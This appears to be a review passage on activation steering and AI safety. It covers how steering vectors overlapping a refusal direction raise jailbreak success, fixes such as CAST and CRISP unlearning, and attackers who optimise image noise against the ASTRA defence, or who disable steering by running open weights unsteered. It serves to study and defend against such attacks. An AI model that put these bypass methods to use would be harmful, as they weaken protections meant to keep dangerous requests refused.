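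Removing the overlap between the steering vector v and the refusal direction r solves only part of the problem. When Li and colleagues replaced v with v − (r · v)r, which leaves the component along r unchanged at that layer, the average change in attack success fell by only 11% to 25%. Refusal may depend on several directions, and later layers can rebuild the component. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the side effects across 67 behaviours in three language models.

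### Can the harmful part be removed?

Li and Kasneci (2026) argue in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* that steering can preserve alignment if one learns which direction to remove from the steering vector instead of assuming that it is r. Their method, CAST, looks for a direction whose removal restores refusals of harmful requests as far as possible, under two constraints. With the modified vector, the model must behave much as it did with the original when the intended trait is relevant, and it must not refuse more harmless requests than the unsteered model.

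The tests used three language models and vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows attack success averaged over the three traits and seven attack conditions, three of which used jailbreaks that CAST was not trained on.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
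| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

On average, the corrected vectors had 105% of the original vectors' effect on the steered traits in Qwen2.5-7B, 88% in Qwen2.5-14B and 113% in Llama-3.1-8B. On XSTest, refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 3.2 points relative to the unsteered model.

This is good evidence that much of the damage is avoidable, but weaker evidence that CAST only removes something harmful from the vector. If it did only that, attack success should return to its unsteered level, but on Qwen2.5-7B it fell almost nine points below that level. The corrected vector must therefore itself push towards refusal, which the training objective allows. Li and Kasneci also chose the three traits that were easiest to steer, and both worked on the earlier study of the problem, so an independent test would be valuable.

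All of these results come from language models, and a search found no multimodal replication. The same thing could plausibly happen in a vision-language model, in two ways. A vector added inside the language model could overlap with the refusal direction, as in these studies. An edit that suppresses an object could also hide what makes a request dangerous. If a model no longer recognises a weapon in a photograph, it may answer a question about the photograph that it would otherwise have refused. Tests of object suppression such as SAUCE's measure whether the model still recognises other objects, so they would not reveal a loss of refusals.

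### Steering can be switched off

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) object in *CRISP* that steering leaves the unwanted knowledge in the weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model without steering, so it offers no protection once a developer releases the weights publicly.

*CRISP* uses sparse autoencoder features to change the weights instead. It finds features that fire more on texts about the unwanted subject than on related harmless texts, then fine-tunes the model so that they stop firing. Two further terms in the training loss are meant to keep activations on harmless texts close to the original and preserve fluent writing. On Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous biology from 68.3% to 30.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on ordinary biology questions fell from 76.8% to 74.1%. Fluency on prompts about biology suffered more,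 falling from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2. Two earlier unlearning methods scored 0.56 and 0.25.

Steering usually takes less work to set up than fine-tuning or unlearning, unless it needs a new autoencoder. It also adds little running time. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, found that their defence, ASTRA, added less than 0.6 milliseconds per token in models that needed 27 to 173 milliseconds. Fine-tuning and unlearning need examples of what to keep as well as what to remove, but they add no running time if the new weights replace the old ones.

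Steering is easier to reverse than a change to the weights, because undoing a weight change requires the original weights or more training. How much more durable weight changes are depends on how much retraining it takes to bring the knowledge back. Low scores on multiple-choice questions don't measure this, because a model can fail to use knowledge that it could quickly recover.

The two approaches overlap because a developer can build some steering edits into the weights. Adding the same vector αv to every token is equivalent to changing a bias term from b to b + αv, and *Nullu* builds a projection into a weight matrix. A user can't disable such an edit by deleting a line of code. Edits that depend on the input, such as the gates in the most selective defences, are harder to build in.

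How much persistence matters depends on who wants the suppression. Someone who uses CLIP to sort photographs wants it to ignore misleading words, and has no reason to switch the edit off unless they need the model to read text. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep steering on for every user. The objection in *CRISP* is decisive when the person running the model wants the suppressed content.

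### Which models have researchers tested?

The table lists the models in the main multimodal studies.

| Target | Study | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Written words | Joseph and colleagues (also hair colour and backgrounds) | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
| Written words | Hufe and colleagues | Five CLIP models, ViT-B to ViT-bigG |
| Written words | Liu and colleagues | Five CLIP models, ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14; Qwen3-VL 8B, InternVL3.5 8B, Gemma-3 12B |
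| Personal attributes, backgrounds | Chuang and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50, ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14 |
| Objects | SAUCE | LLaVA-1.5 7B, Llama-3.2 Vision 11B |
| Objects | Theodoridis and colleagues | Five models under 4B |
| Unanswerable questions | Hasanov and colleagues | Qwen3.5 2B, LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B |
| Harmful content | ASTRA, NullSteer | Qwen2-VL 7B, MiniGPT-4 13B, LLaVA-1.5 13B |
| Harmful content | MoRAS | LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, two others |
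| Harmful content | MARS | Gemma3 4B, Molmo2 8B, InternVL3.5 8B, Qwen3-VL 8B, Qwen3.5 9B |
| Harmful content | DACO | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, LLaVA-1.6 7B, InternVL3.5 8B |

Results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. The largest generative models named here, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, have 13 billion parameters and date from 2023. In the safety study by Li and colleagues, the same overlap with the refusal direction had a larger effect on attack success in larger Qwen models. The slope of this relationship grew by about half from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

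### Attackers who know the defence

Most tests use attacks designed for the undefended model. A stricter test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence. The amount that ASTRA subtracts along its harmful direction v depends on

max(0, (h − h₀) · v)

where h₀ is an average activation. If the product is zero or negative, the model runs unsteered, so an attacker who knows v and h₀ can try to find images that keep it there.

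Wang and colleagues gave the attacker the model's weights, v, h₀ and the steering strength, and optimised the noise in the images against the defended model. The table shows attack success averaged over four noise levels. The third column is for attacks that were not adapted to the defence, and its LLaVA figure comes from the NullSteer paper's comparison.

| Model | No defence | ASTRA, attacker unaware | ASTRA, attacker aware |
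|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 48.6% | 11.7% | 18.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 54.3% | 10.4% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 71.5% | 11.2% | 61.6% |

On Qwen2-VL, ASTRA lowers attack success by 60 points against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, but by only 10 against one who does. Wang and colleagues conclude that protection remains robust "in most cases", which is fair for MiniGPT-4 but not for Qwen2-VL. The defence worked better on Qwen2-VL when the attacker was trying to elicit toxic text, with an average toxicity score of 17% compared with 53% for the undefended model. Even these results may overstate the defence's strength, because the attacks were all found with one optimisation method and a better method could find stronger ones.

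NullSteer's similar test on MiniGPT-4 showed a smaller loss, but it covered only one model. The tests on written words described earlier used computer-added text, photographed notes and generated signs, none of it optimised to evade the edited attention heads or features. An attacker who can query the edited CLIP could try many fonts, sizes and positions and keep whichever still works.

None of the studies in the table tested a closed frontier model. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which ordinary interfaces don't give outside researchers, and Goyal and Daumé note that prompting remains the practical alternative for closed models. The companies that own these models could run the experiments. The lack of results in these papers therefore doesn't show that steering would fail on closed models, or that nobody has tried it.
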